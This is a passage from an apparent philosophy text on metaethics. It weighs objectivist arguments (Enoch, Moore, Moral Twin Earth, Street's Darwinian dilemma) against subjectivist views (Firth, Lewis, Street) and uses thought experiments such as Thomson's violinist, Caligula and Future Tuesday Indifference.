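3. We have no strong reason to think that this appearance is misleading.
4. Therefore we should accept that moral truths are independent of what anyone thinks or feels.

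Psychologists have studied how far premise 1 is true of people in general, and their results are more mixed than Enoch's confidence suggests. Even if the premise is true, its implications are limited, as Enoch acknowledges. Many Catholics treat their church's doctrines as true whatever anybody believes, which shows what the world would have to be like for Catholicism to be true, but not that it is true. Similarly, Enoch's tests show only that moral talk *aspires* to objectivity, so an error theorist can accept all of them.

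So the argument depends mostly on premises 2 and 3. Sepielli, in a review of Enoch's *Taking Morality Seriously* that shares the book's title, compares the appearance of objective reasons to a stick that looks bent in water. Normally you should believe what you see, but once you know about refraction, you have no reason to think the stick is bent, even though it still looks bent. Similarly, if we had a good explanation of why morality would seem objective even if it weren't, its seeming objective would give us no reason to think it is. Persistent moral disagreement is one familiar reason for suspicion, and the evolutionary argument later in this section is another.

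The test about the imagined society has a more specific weakness, which is that someone can give Enoch's answer without being an objectivist. Suppose that "wrong" just means "forbidden by the standards that we, here and now, actually have". When we think about the sexist society, we apply our actual standards to it and conclude that discrimination is still wrong there. Street calls this move "rigidifying" and refuses to count the result as realism, since the members of the other society could make the same move with their own word "wrong", and nobody could show that either side had made a mistake.

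### Enoch's argument from conflicts

Enoch's argument about coin tosses is an attempt to get more out of moral disagreement than what it feels like. *Robust realism* (2026), a handout for a university ethics course, sets it out as a reduction to absurdity, and the handout's version runs roughly like this:

1. Suppose that moral judgments simply report preferences, like a preference for tennis over the cinema.
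2. Then moral conflicts are just conflicts of preference.
3. In conflicts of preference we ought to find an impartial solution, such as tossing a coin, and it is wrong to insist on getting our own way.
4. So in moral conflicts we ought to find an impartial solution, and it is wrong to insist on getting our own way.
5. But in moral conflicts we may often stand our ground.
6. Therefore moral judgments do not simply report preferences.

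In *Enoch's Defense of Robust Meta-Ethical Realism*, Björnsson and Francén Olinder describe the cases meant to persuade us of premises 3 and 5. In the first, two friends want to spend the evening together, but one wants to play tennis and the other wants to see a film. They should toss a coin or take turns. In the second, two researchers have to choose between a method that causes animals serious suffering and a slightly more expensive one that doesn't. The researcher who cares about the animals doesn't have to toss a coin. She is more like someone defusing a bomb who knows that the red wire is the one to cut, while her partner wrongly insists on the blue one.

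Enoch admits that nobody holds the view in premise 1. He hopes the argument will generalize to every theory on which moral truth depends on our responses, but his critics dispute this. Manne and Sobel, in *Disagreeing about How to Disagree*, begin by challenging premise 3. If you have two watches and I want both, you don't owe me one. If I wish there were more stars in the sky and you like it as it is, neither of us is under any pressure to become indifferent. The friends should compromise because each of them would rather do either activity together than go off alone, and this need to coordinate may fully explain our reaction.

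Manne and Sobel then add the same need for joint action to a moral dispute. Two people agree that saving a child matters far more than anything else, and the child will die unless they act together. They have argued, without agreeing, about which of two equally safe rescue methods is morally slightly better. Manne and Sobel think the two people should toss a coin. That seems right, and it is awkward for Enoch, because the dispute is still moral but standing your ground is no longer appropriate.

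Non-objectivists can also explain the cases in which we should stand our ground. In a similar case of Sepielli's, you and I find a stray dog, and I want to look for its owner while you want to torture it. Sepielli points out that the dog has interests too, so a solution that was impartial between all three of us would not involve flipping a coin. Björnsson and Francén Olinder offer a more general explanation. To judge that an act is right is already to judge that it takes proper account of everyone's preferences, so someone who insists on it is not putting their own preferences first merely because they are theirs. This explanation does not require moral facts that are independent of us.

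Enoch's argument shows that moral opinions can't be just like tastes in restaurants. It is much less effective against a subjectivist or non-cognitivist who can explain how moral attitudes differ from tastes, which any serious version of those views must do anyway.

### Moore's open question

G. E. Moore gives the most famous argument for non-naturalism in *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the opening chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). He tries to show that "good" stands for something simple that we cannot define. According to Shackel (2021), Moore argues that the word must stand for something complex, for nothing, or for something simple, and then rules out the first two.

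To rule out complexity, he takes the proposal that to be good is to be something we desire to desire. This sounds plausible at first. But we can go on to ask whether it is good to desire to desire a thing, and the question makes perfect sense. It is not the tangled question of whether we desire to desire to desire to desire it. Moore thinks the same will happen with any other definition. In a more general form:

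1. If "good" meant the same as some natural description, such as "pleasant", then the question "This is pleasant, but is it good?" would be as pointless as "This is pleasant, but is it pleasant?"
2. The question is not pointless, and neither is the corresponding question for any other natural description.
3. So "good" does not mean the same as any natural description.
4. Therefore goodness is not a natural property.

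Early critics objected to premise 2. A naturalist who thinks that "good" means "pleasant" also thinks the question is closed, so Moore seems to assume what he has to prove. A correct definition can also tell people something new about a word they have used all their lives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy* (2005) replies on Moore's behalf that when we accept a correct definition, we usually see eventually that it only spells out what we already meant. But someone who becomes convinced that only pleasure is good doesn't come to think that "pleasure is good" merely explains a word.

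The most damaging objection targets the step from line 3 to line 4, not premise 2. "This is water, but is it H2O?" was once an open question, and chemists settled it by experiment. So two words can differ in meaning and still refer to the same property. Moore's argument therefore doesn't rule out that goodness is a natural property we have to discover.

Non-naturalists answer that goodness is not like water. Derek Parfit argued that our idea of water has a gap. We think of water as whatever stuff explains the behavior of rivers and lakes, and being H2O fills that gap. He saw no such gap in our idea of goodness. Boyd would disagree, because he thinks "good" refers to whatever causally regulates our use of the word.

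Even if Moore's argument succeeds, it doesn't show that there are any moral facts. The non-cognitivists who came after Moore borrowed it and explained in their own way why it works. They held that calling something good commits you to pursuing it, and that no mere description does that. The argument threatens any attempt to define moral words in other terms. Moore's own example defines "good" as what we desire to desire, which would suit a subjectivist better than it suits Boyd.

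### Moral Twin Earth

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons tested Boyd's kind of naturalism with an imagined case adapted from Hilary Putnam's story about a planet called Twin Earth. In Putnam's story, the planet's rivers and lakes contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition, and the people there call it "water". Most philosophers agree that their word refers to their liquid and ours refers to H2O. If someone from Earth says "Water is H2O" and someone from Twin Earth says "Water is not H2O", both can be right, and they aren't disagreeing.

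On Moral Twin Earth, people use the words "good" and "right" much as we do, to decide what to do and to judge one another. But suppose that on Earth the property that causally regulates the use of "right" concerns the consequences of actions, while on Moral Twin Earth it concerns duties that hold whatever the consequences. An Earthling considering Footbridge says that pushing the man is right, and a Twin Earthling says that it isn't.

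1. If Boyd's theory of reference is correct, the two speakers are talking about different properties, and so they are not disagreeing.
2. They are disagreeing.
3. Therefore Boyd's theory of reference is not correct.

In Brun's terms, the story about the two planets is the scenario, the question is whether the speakers disagree, and premise 2 is the verdict. This verdict is not a moral one, since you can think that the two speakers disagree without having any opinion about whether to push the man. The case uses our sense of when people are contradicting each other to test a theory of what moral words refer to.

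*A Simple Escape from Moral Twin Earth* explains that the objection applies to naturalists who rely on a causal theory of reference, so a naturalist could look for a different theory of how moral words refer. Others reject premise 2. *Biting the Bullet on Moral Twin Earth* (2014) reports that several philosophers have advised naturalists to accept that the speakers don't disagree, even if intuition suggests otherwise. In *A dose of reality for moral twin earth*, Wisdom (2021) remarked that nobody had tried to test the argument's core assumption in nearly thirty years of replies.

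If an objectivist accepts that the Earthling and the Twin Earthling are both right, each in their own sense of "right", then neither can accuse the other of a mistake about whether to push the man. According to Street, a genuine realist must say that two such communities can really disagree and that there is an independent fact about which of them, if either, is correct. A naturalist who gives up both claims still has natural facts, but loses much of what made objectivism attractive.

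### What a verdict is evidence of

Intuitionists are objectivists who think we can know some moral truths without inferring them from anything else. The philosopher Michael Huemer describes an intuition as an intellectual appearance. For example, the claim that it is unjust to punish someone for a crime they did not commit seems true before you have thought of any argument for it. He holds that we are justified in believing things are as they appear until we find grounds for doubt. On this view, a verdict about an imagined case gives you some reason to believe it, much as seeing a chair across the room gives you some reason to believe the chair is there, though you could be wrong in either case.

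Intuitionism is more modest than its reputation. Moore denied that intuition is infallible, though critics used to accuse intuitionists of inventing a special sense for detecting moral properties. Garcia (2021), in *Intuitions in 21st-Century Moral Philosophy*, quotes W. D. Ross's remark that the convictions of thoughtful and well-educated people "are the data of ethics". Ross added that we must reject some of them, as we reject illusions, when they conflict with convictions that stand up better to reflection. Intuitionists can therefore use reflective equilibrium, as long as they think some judgments are credible before the process begins.

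Robert Audi, a more recent intuitionist, counts a verdict as an intuition only if the person holds it firmly and understands what they are judging, and the verdict is neither inferred from premises nor dependent on a theory. A libertarian who says you may unplug yourself because all people own their bodies is applying a theory, so that verdict gives the theory no extra support.

Intuitionists don't have to trust verdicts about particular cases. Ross's main examples of self-evident truths are general principles, such as that we have a duty to keep promises unless a stronger duty overrides it. Moore did use imagined cases, but they had none of the distracting details of the violinist case. To find out whether something was good in itself, he asked whether a universe containing only that thing would be good.

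Boyd treats verdicts more like the observations of a trained scientist. A physicist who looks at a trail of droplets in a cloud chamber sees at once that a charged particle has passed through. That judgment depends on years of training and a body of theory, and it is reliable only because the theory is roughly true. Moral verdicts, on this view, are reliable if the moral beliefs behind them are roughly true and experience has had a chance to correct them. David Copp, another naturalist, makes a related point with an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Epistemology* reports. Most of us can recognize a dollar bill although we couldn't explain the economic and legal conditions that make it one. Copp thinks a morally sensitive person can likewise be justified in judging that it is wrong to burn a cat alive, provided that their sensitivity is reliable, even if they can't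 explain why it is.

Boyd and Huemer will therefore treat outlandish cases differently. For Huemer, an intuition is an appearance, which counts as evidence however strange the case, and a simplified story can even make it clearer. Boyd sees intuitions as trained judgments, which are most reliable on the kinds of cases they were trained on.

An objectivist can hope that a thought experiment will settle a moral question in the most ambitious sense, by leading someone to know a moral truth. In Thomson's picnic-table case, the mayor either may turn the trolley or may not. On this view, when people answered differently, at least one side had the facts wrong, even if their answers also revealed different priorities. The objectivist therefore has more to explain than anyone else. A subjectivist who uses your verdict as evidence of your own attitudes only has to explain how you come to know your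 own mind, whereas the objectivist has to explain why your reactions to a story would match facts that would be the same if you had reacted in the opposite way.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

Street argues that objectivists cannot explain this. Hers is a debunking argument, meaning an argument that a belief loses support because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. She aims it at objectivism about all values, moral ones included:

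1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on which evaluative judgments people make.
2. If objectivism is true, then either this influence had nothing to do with the independent evaluative truths or it had something to do with them.
3. If it had nothing to do with them, most of our evaluative judgments are probably off track.
4. If it had something to do with them, then natural selection must have favored ancestors who could grasp evaluative truths.
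5. But that is a poor scientific explanation of the judgments we make.
6. Therefore objectivists have to accept either that most of our evaluative judgments are probably off track or a poor scientific explanation.

For premise 1, Street lists some judgments that people make almost everywhere, such as that we have reason to do what helps us survive, that we owe more to our own children than to strangers, and that we should return favors. She contrasts these with their opposites. Nobody thinks that a favor is a reason to harm the person who did it, or that altruists deserve punishment, and creatures who did think so would not have left many descendants. Chimpanzees, too, seem to feel some pull towards helping those who have helped them. In Street's account, selection acted on basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for some response, and those tendencies shaped the moral opinions we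 later formed. She doesn't claim that we inherit the opinions themselves. If we had evolved like lions, whose males kill cubs that are not their own, our considered views about infanticide would probably be different. She admits that this account is partly speculative and that her conclusion depends on its being roughly right.

To illustrate premise 3, Street says that if natural selection has no connection with evaluative truth, letting it shape your values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer. You might get there, but only by luck. Street argues that we can't count on centuries of reflection to have corrected our values, because when we reflect we can only test some evaluative judgments against others. If the whole stock was bad to begin with, so are the judgments we use to test the rest. This is the earlier worry about coherent prejudice, now applied to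 everyone.

An objectivist who prefers the other option says that natural selection led us toward true moral judgments, perhaps because ancestors who could see what they had reason to do were more likely to survive. Street compares this with what she calls the adaptive link account, on which the judgment that you should feed your children was useful simply because it got people to feed their children. A reflex that pulls your hand off a hot surface is useful in the same way, and it works without any perception of what you ought to do.

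She thinks the adaptive link account is better in every respect. It doesn't require independent truths. It is also clearer, because noticing a predator obviously helps you survive, while it is hard to see how noticing a non-natural fact would, since such a fact can't harm you. And it explains more. It predicts people's deep tendency to favor their own group over outsiders, while someone who thinks that selection tracked the truth has to say either that outsiders really do matter less or that the tracking failed here for some other reason.

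Street's own view avoids the problem. If evaluative truth depends on our attitudes, it is no surprise that attitudes shaped by natural selection are often connected with the truth.

### Replies to Street

Some objectivists defend tracking. In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) argues that the three main objections to it fail. Naturalists have an advantage here, because if goodness consists partly in health and friendship, our ancestors could have gained from noticing it. Street thinks this only moves the problem, because we would still need to explain how selection led us to the correct view about *which* natural facts are the moral ones. Creatures with different needs and instincts might have settled on others.

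Enoch's reply is more widely discussed. He grants that moral facts cause nothing and don't depend on our judgments. He proposes that a third factor, the goodness of survival, connects the judgments with the facts. He also used this factor against the charge that all our intuitions are unreliable. Creatures that believe survival is good will tend to do what helps them survive, so selection spreads the belief, and the belief is true even though nobody had to perceive the goodness. Enoch accepts that it is lucky that what evolution "aims" at is good, but he thinks the luck is small.

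Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, starts with a similar claim, that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, evolution has given us many true beliefs about value by making us enjoy some things and hate others. If it is false, we are badly wrong about value, and a skeptical conclusion is no longer far-fetched. Skarsaune concludes that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the worries about knowledge that objectivists already had.

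Critics usually object that third-factor explanations assume a moral belief is true when the reliability of moral beliefs is in question. Sepielli asks what entitles Enoch to start by assuming that survival is good. Björnsson and Francén Olinder think the explanation is too easy, because anyone could explain why their beliefs match the facts if they were allowed to assume what the facts are. They add that we would find the same moral judgments plausible whether or not they were true, so finding them plausible doesn't indicate that they are true.

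These complaints are fair, but it would be very hard to do without any assumptions from the area under suspicion. We can't show that eyesight is reliable, for example, without relying on things we have seen. It is more useful to ask how much Enoch's assumption explains. It seems to explain why we would be right about a limited range of things, namely survival and what promotes it. It is much less clear how the goodness of survival could explain why we would be right about promises, or about the difference between turning a trolley and pushing a man.

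Other objectivists reply that Street's argument proves too much. Numbers don't cause anything either, and natural selection presumably shaped our ability to count. Enoch points out that observation and experiment seem no more relevant to mathematics than to ethics, yet hardly anyone doubts that we have mathematical knowledge. He suggests that any good account of how we know things without observation will cover moral knowledge too. A seminar handout, *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), describes a similar response. If evolution undermines independent facts about what we have reason to *do*, it should also undermine such facts about what we have reason to *believe*, and many philosophers find that incredible.

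The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks, because it is hard to explain why correct subtraction was useful to our ancestors without assuming that it was correct. Suppose two lions go into a cave and one comes out. An ancestor who concluded that the cave was empty would be in danger, because two minus one is one and there is still a lion inside. By contrast, parents who feel obliged to feed their children will leave more descendants whether or not they have any such obligation. An objectivist can answer that the lion causes the danger, not the number one, and that we could describe the danger without mentioning numbers. If so, the case for believing in independent numbers is no better than the case for believing in independent values. That would protect objectivists from the charge that facts which cause nothing are unknowable, but it would not show which of their moral beliefs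 are true.

### The violinist as evidence

If objectivism is correct, it is either true or false that unplugging yourself would be unjust to the violinist, regardless of what any reader thinks. If it is false, the hospital director is wrong to say otherwise, even if he has convinced everyone on the ward.

If it seems obvious to a reader that you may unplug yourself from the violinist, Huemer would say they can keep believing it until they find a reason for doubt. Street offers one. We would expect natural selection to produce creatures who put their own bodies and freedom ahead of a stranger's needs, so we can explain why people reach the verdict without supposing that it is correct. Enoch's third-factor reply helps little here. It assumes that survival is good, and since the violinist's survival is at stake, it supports staying, if anything.

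An objectivist has a stronger case with the version in which a stranger is connected to the violinist. If it still seems clear that the stranger may leave, self-interest is not directly producing the verdict. Other evolutionary explanations remain, since selection could have favored a general reluctance to let people seize one another's bodies, which makes almost everyone safer. But removing self-interest, the explanation most awkward for an objectivist, gives the objectivist a better claim to have learned something about rights.

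Boyd's followers would put less weight on the story, however it is told, because nobody has experience judging cases of kidnapped kidney donors. They could instead compare people's health, freedom and trust in doctors when hospitals may use living people's bodies without consent and when they may not. The results might very strongly support a rule against the practice, but they would be less useful for deciding whether someone already attached to the violinist would act unjustly by leaving him.

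## Subjectivism: verdicts as evidence of what a person values

Subjectivists think moral claims are true or false depending on somebody's attitudes. If they are right, there are no moral facts independent of attitudes for your reaction to the violinist case to match. If the attitudes are yours, your reaction is an obvious source of evidence about them.

In the simplest version of subjectivism, "Stealing is wrong" means "I disapprove of stealing", and it is true if the speaker does disapprove. The speaker is reporting a state of mind, like a patient who tells the doctor "My knee hurts". A patient can also express the pain by groaning. The groan and the report are easy to confuse because both let the doctor know about the knee, but only the report can be true or false. Ayer thought moral claims were more like the groan, which makes him a non-cognitivist. A simple subjectivist thinks they are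 like the report, and so believes in moral truths, though they are truths about the speaker.

According to Joyce's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no professional philosopher holds the simple view, although people often have it in mind when they dismiss the idea that morality depends on us. Philosophers who accept that idea have built more elaborate theories, mostly to avoid the simple view's faults.

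### Attitudes under better conditions

Suppose that what is good depends on what Mary approves of. This could mean what she approves of now, or what she *would* approve of in some better condition, for example if she knew more. Idealised subjectivists hold the second view, but they disagree about what the better condition is and whose attitudes count.

Roderick Firth proposed in 1952 that an act is right if an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows everything relevant, has no personal stake and feels no passion that could distort its judgment. Firth called his theory objectivist because it doesn't require such an observer to exist. But it is subjectivist in the sense used here, because the observer's approval makes the act right.

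In *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), David Lewis held that something is a value if we would be disposed to value it under ideal conditions. For Lewis, to value something is to want to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes the craving would go away does not value smoking. The ideal condition is the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, so we should picture in detail what it would be like to have it.

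Street calls her theory of reasons constructivism. According to John Danaher's commentary on her work, *Objectivity and Truth* (2010), the theory holds that a fact is a reason for you to do something if your judgment that it is one withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of your other judgments about reasons. Your reasons therefore depend on the judgments you start with. Julia Driver's chapter in Kirchin's *Reading Parfit* (2017) quotes Street's remark that if you had "come alive with an entirely different set of evaluative attitudes", your reasons would have been entirely different.

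| Theory | Whose attitudes count | In what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Simple subjectivism | The speaker's | As they are now |
| Firth | An ideal observer's | Fully informed, impartial and dispassionate |
| Lewis | "Ours" | After imagining the thing as fully as possible |
| Street | Those of the person whose reasons are in question | After testing each judgment about reasons against the others |

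### Motivation and economy

People who sincerely judge that an act is wrong usually feel some reluctance to do it. Subjectivists offer an explanation:

1. Someone who judges that an act is wrong normally has some motivation to avoid it.
2. A belief cannot motivate anyone without the help of a desire or a similar attitude.
3. If wrongness consists in the person's own disapproval, then anyone who correctly judges an act to be wrong already has such an attitude.
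4. If wrongness is independent of attitudes, the motivation needs a separate explanation.
5. Therefore subjectivism explains moral motivation more easily than objectivism does.

Premise 2 comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, and many objectivists reject it. Other objectivists accept it and say that most people want to do what is right. But a morality with no connection to what anybody cares about would be odd. One reader of Danaher's commentary wrote that if someone told them the ideal morality consisted of counting blades of grass, they would conclude that the two of them were talking about different things.

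Idealisation weakens the argument, because the attitudes in premise 3 may no longer be ones the person has. You could learn that a better-informed version of you would disapprove of eating meat and still feel no disapproval when you order a steak. Firth's ideal observer is further removed, since it isn't a version of you at all. Joyce points out that an ideal observer might disapprove of stealing a newspaper, while drunken Vikings might cheer it. We need to know why the thief should care so much more about the observer's imaginary reaction than the Vikings', and calling the observer's disapproval "moral wrongness" does not give the thief a reason to care.

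The other main argument for subjectivism is that it requires only people's attitudes, which everyone agrees exist and psychologists can study. Subjectivists don't have to add non-natural facts or explain how we detect them. This favors subjectivism over objectivism but not over error theory or non-cognitivism, whose defenders do without moral facts. Subjectivists can reply that their view, unlike those two, allows for moral truth and moral knowledge.

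Parfit argued that subjectivism's theoretical economy is an illusion. As Kirchin explains the argument, if "what you have most reason to do" just means "what would best fulfil your fully informed desires", then the subjectivist's central claim is only that the act that would best fulfil those desires would best fulfil them. To say anything substantial, subjectivists have to use "reason" in some other sense, and then we can ask whether the claim is true. A subjectivist could reply, as naturalists do to Moore, that "water is H2O" is informative too. That would answer the charge of triviality, but the claim would still need support, and Parfit thought imagined cases refute it.

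### Infallible speakers and lost disagreements

Simple subjectivists make it remarkably hard to be wrong about morality. Take a slaveholder who says that slavery is permissible:

1. If simple subjectivism is true, what he says is true as long as he does not disapprove of slavery.
2. If he is sincere, he almost certainly knows whether he disapproves of it.
3. So if simple subjectivism is true, he is almost certainly right.
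4. But he is wrong.
5. Therefore simple subjectivism is false.

Premise 2 needs the word "almost" because people can misread themselves. Driver describes a woman, also called Mary, who believes she most wants to be productive. After a few years of long hours at medical school, her life seems empty, and she realises that she wanted personally meaningful work all along. A slaveholder might similarly discover that he had disapproved of slavery for years without admitting it. But this kind of mistake doesn't rescue the theory, because a slaveholder who knew his own mind perfectly would still be wrong about slavery.

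Simple subjectivism also turns moral disagreements into mere differences in attitude. You say that you may unplug yourself from the violinist, and the hospital director says that you may not. If each of you is reporting an attitude, you are both telling the truth, and neither contradicts the other, just as your "I'm hungry" doesn't contradict his "I'm not". Charles Stevenson's reply, that attitudes can themselves clash, belongs with non-cognitivism. A similar problem arises when one person's attitudes change. Someone who used to defend eating meat and now condemns it has to say that their old statements were true when they made them, so they can't easily call the change progress.

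Idealisation lets subjectivists avoid treating people as infallible, because nobody knows perfectly what they would approve of under better conditions. If the slaveholder would have condemned slavery after fully imagining life as a slave, then on Lewis's theory he was wrong, however sincere he was. But a slaveholder who fully imagined that life and still didn't care would have made no mistake about his own values.

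Disagreement is harder to account for. On Firth's theory, you and the director disagree because you have different opinions about what the same observer would approve of, but he may not care what that observer thinks. Subjectivists can solve this by replacing the observer with an improved version of each person, since most of us have some interest in what we would think if we knew more. But your improved self and the director's may react differently, in which case you are both right again and no longer disagree. Joyce presents these two problems as a dilemma for idealised subjectivists.

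Lewis tries to have both by saying "we", which works if human beings are similar enough underneath, though he did not promise that they are. He also conceded that, strictly speaking, genuine values would have to meet an impossible condition, so the things we would value under ideal conditions only imperfectly deserve to be called values. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes him as adding that what to make of this is "mainly a matter of temperament".

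### The ideally coherent Caligula

Street tests her theory on a character from Gibbard, an ideally coherent Caligula who values torturing children and whose other values and beliefs all fit with this one. Reflection would not change his mind, just as it would not change the mind of the person who believes in killing at random. According to Street, Caligula has a reason to torture children.

Some constructivists follow Immanuel Kant and deny that Caligula is possible, because they think anyone who acts for reasons is committed to certain values, such as respect for human dignity. Street sides with Hume and thinks there are no values that every possible agent must share. Dworkin thought cases like this were enough to decide in favor of objectivism, because only objectivists can say that torture is wrong always and everywhere. He thought this was so even if objectivists couldn't explain how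 we know moral truths.

According to Danaher, Street replies that hardly any real person could meet the conditions. This is surely right, because actual torturers tend to want things, such as affection, that fit badly with cruelty. The rarity of such people makes the result less alarming in practice, but Street's theory is supposed to cover every possible agent. Street also thinks that Caligula's reasons would seem less counterintuitive if we imagined him in full and vivid detail. This reply has some force too, because we can easily picture an ordinary sadist with a few suppressed doubts instead, and such a man might well have reason to stop.

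Street also replies that Caligula's reason to torture children gives the rest of us no reason to join in or leave him alone. We can condemn him by our own values, and we would be entitled to stop him. Street therefore need not tolerate him, but she must admit that he has made no mistake, though an objectivist who told him he was mistaken would be no more likely to stop him. Whether that admission is intolerable depends on how much someone wants from morality.

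For a subjectivist, whether a moral claim is true depends on whose attitudes count. On Street's theory, Caligula's own attitudes determine his reasons. A subjectivist about the word "wrong" could instead look to the speaker's attitudes. Then "Caligula acts wrongly" is true when you say it, provided you would still disapprove after reflection, though Caligula could truthfully deny it. On Firth's theory, if an ideal observer would disapprove of torture, nobody could truthfully deny that torture is wrong. Street defines normative truth as what follows "from within the practical point of view". Schwartz and Velasco ask whether this means the point of view of the particular person or of agents in general, and argue that even an ordinary claim such as "Ann has reason to buy a calculator" follows from neither.

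Driver wants a theory in Hume's spirit that doesn't leave morality to individual quirks. She bases moral reasons on the practical point of view that human beings share as social creatures, and especially on sympathy. These reasons would have been different if human nature had been different, but they don't vary with each personality. She acknowledges a risk of circularity, since a theorist who begins with approval of concern for others seems to have assumed morality from the start. She thinks a purely naturalistic description of the starting points can avoid this. Her theory handles the case of an ordinary person who is briefly indifferent to others well, but its implications are less clear for a Caligula who has no sympathy to appeal to.

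Kantymir objects more broadly that personal values cannot give moral claims their authority. When people say that black lives matter, they mean that everyone, whatever their attitudes, has reason to treat black people in certain ways. Street can say that most people's values, made coherent, would support this, but not that everyone's would.

Another objection is that Street's theory could defeat itself. Suppose Dworkin judges that cruelty gives him a reason to object, and that it would do so even if he came to think otherwise after full reflection. If this judgment withstands scrutiny from his other judgments, it seems to pass Street's own test, even though it is objectivist. Street replies that it could not withstand scrutiny, because Dworkin has no good explanation of how evolution could have led him to independent truths. This defense depends on her Darwinian argument, so an objectivist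 who is satisfied by Enoch's reply to that argument could hold a coherent set of beliefs that includes objectivism.

### Agony on a future Tuesday

Parfit's best-known case against subjectivism is about prudence. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he never cares about what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. He has no false beliefs about Tuesdays or pain, and his indifference is a bare fact about him.

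1. If a person's reasons depend only on what they would want when informed and coherent, this man has no reason to avoid agony next Tuesday.
2. He does have a reason to avoid it.
3. Therefore reasons do not depend only on what a person would want when informed and coherent.

Street replies that premise 2 loses its appeal once we fill in the story. Richard Chappell's *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) describes the two versions she considers. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he desperately wants the pain to stop. His earlier selves are plotting against his Tuesday self, who will try to undo the plot. It is almost as if a different person took over his body once a week, so his choice looks more like cruelty to someone else than a foolish way to treat himself.

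In the other version, the indifference lasts throughout Tuesday. He feels the pain but stays calm, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He may not be suffering, so it is no longer obvious that he is irrational.

Chappell thinks this second version is no longer Parfit's case. The man, whom he calls Indy, has a mind that works differently on Tuesdays. Even in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell that it was Tuesday because pain had stopped bothering him. Parfit's case should concern a man whose pain feels the same every day and who discounts it only because it falls on a Tuesday. Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice. A machine can give him the complete experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by convincing him that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses the moderate suffering, he was never really indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays,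 but if he chooses the intense suffering, he no longer seems reasonable.

This is a good repair of the case, and it leaves subjectivists with two main options. They could add a rule that a coherent person treats pains alike unless they differ in a non-arbitrary way. But the man doesn't think the difference is arbitrary, so they would need to explain why the rule has authority over him. Or they could accept that he has no reason to avoid the agony, and explain our reaction as evidence that *we* care about pain on any day of the week. The second option is consistent, but it means that Parfit treats the verdict as evidence about the man's reasons, while the subjectivist treats it as evidence about the people judging him. The case can persuade someone who hasn't yet chosen between these readings, but it can't force a committed subjectivist to abandon the view.

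### What a verdict reveals

For a simple subjectivist, a thought experiment measures an attitude that someone has now, and once you know what you feel, there is nothing left to find out. If you say that you disapprove of everything that overrides a right to life, and then find that you don't disapprove of unplugging yourself from the violinist in Thomson's case, your generalisation about your own attitudes was false. The measurement can go wrong if you say what you think a kind person would say, or if you would feel differently in a real hospital bed.

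On an idealised view, a verdict can accurately reflect what you feel now and still be mistaken, because it may not match the attitudes you would have after reflection. Thinking through the case is a step toward those attitudes, and it can teach you something about what you value. Somebody might say at first that you must stay connected for nine months, then think about bedsores, a lost job and a small child at home, and find that they can't demand it of anyone. Somebody else might say at first that you may disconnect, then change their mind after imagining the violinist awake and frightened.

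Lewis's theory gives imagined cases an unusually important role because his ideal condition includes vivid imagination, and a thought experiment brings you a little closer to that condition. For the same reason, his followers should be wary of the bare stories that philosophers prefer. Huemer can welcome a simplified case, but on Lewis's theory the missing details may be the ones that would change your response.

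Sometimes people refuse to imagine what an author asks them to. Driver discusses a very short story in which Craig kills Jack and Jill because their argument is blocking traffic, and the narrator says he did the right thing. Readers who accept talking mice in a story resist this judgment. One explanation is that such a killing could not be right, any more than two and two could make five. Driver thinks readers are unwilling to go against their deep moral commitments, and that this unwillingness is a matter of desire. If she is right, their resistance is good evidence of what they value. It could also interfere with Lewis's method, since someone who refuses to imagine a situation can't find out how they would respond to it.

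### The same cases in a different order

Suppose Leila is inclined to believe three things: you may turn the trolley in Switch, you may not push the man in Footbridge, and there is no moral difference between the two. She can't keep all three. Whenever she reaches a verdict, she looks for a principle that explains it, and the principle makes her surer of the verdict. So the belief she gives up depends on which of the three she considers first.

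| | Switch first | Footbridge first |
|---|---|---|
| First verdict | You may turn the trolley | You may not push the man |
| Principle she adopts | You may kill one person if it is the only way to save five | You may not kill someone who threatens nobody, even to save five |
| How she explains her contrary reaction to the other case | Squeamishness about touching the victim | The ease of pulling a lever |
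| Final view | You may turn the trolley and push the man | You may do neither |

Each final view is consistent and comes with an explanation of why the rejected verdict was tempting. An objectivist will say that at most one of them is right about Footbridge. It is much less clear what a subjectivist who looks to Leila's own reflective attitudes should say.

A subjectivist could reply that Leila hasn't finished reflecting until she knows that the order of the cases made a difference, since knowing this might shake her confidence in either principle. That demand is reasonable, because order affects real people's verdicts too. But suppose Leila learns this, tries the cases again in both orders, and still keeps whichever principle she adopted first.

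It is better to say that a moral claim is true for Leila only if she would accept it at the end of every good path of reflection. It would be odd to call both results right, because she has one set of attitudes before she begins, and "You may push the man" can't be both true and false for her. On this view, there is no truth for her about whether you may push the man, but it is still true for her that turning the trolley in Switch and pushing the man in Footbridge are either both permissible or both impermissible, since she believes this on both paths. If a third order led her to Thomson's view that you may turn the trolley but not push the man, that claim would no longer be true for her, and all three of her original questions would be open. Someone in that position who had to decide what to do on a bridge couldn't rely on the truth about their own values, because there wouldn't be one yet.

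Firth avoids the problem of order because his observer already knows everything and doesn't meet cases one at a time. Firth still has to assume that any two ideal observers would react the same way.

### Why fit principles to cases?

In *Why Should Ethical Anti-Realists Do Ethics?* (2023), Joe Carlsmith asks why anti-realists, who deny that there are independent moral facts, should fit principles to their verdicts. Philosophers compare this to fitting a curve to data. Fitting a curve makes sense if the data are evidence of something, but an anti-realist could simply do whatever seems best in each case. Carlsmith thinks of ethics as a very general form of deciding what to do, which is closer to non-cognitivism than to subjectivism, but subjectivists face the same question.

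One of his examples resembles Singer's pond:

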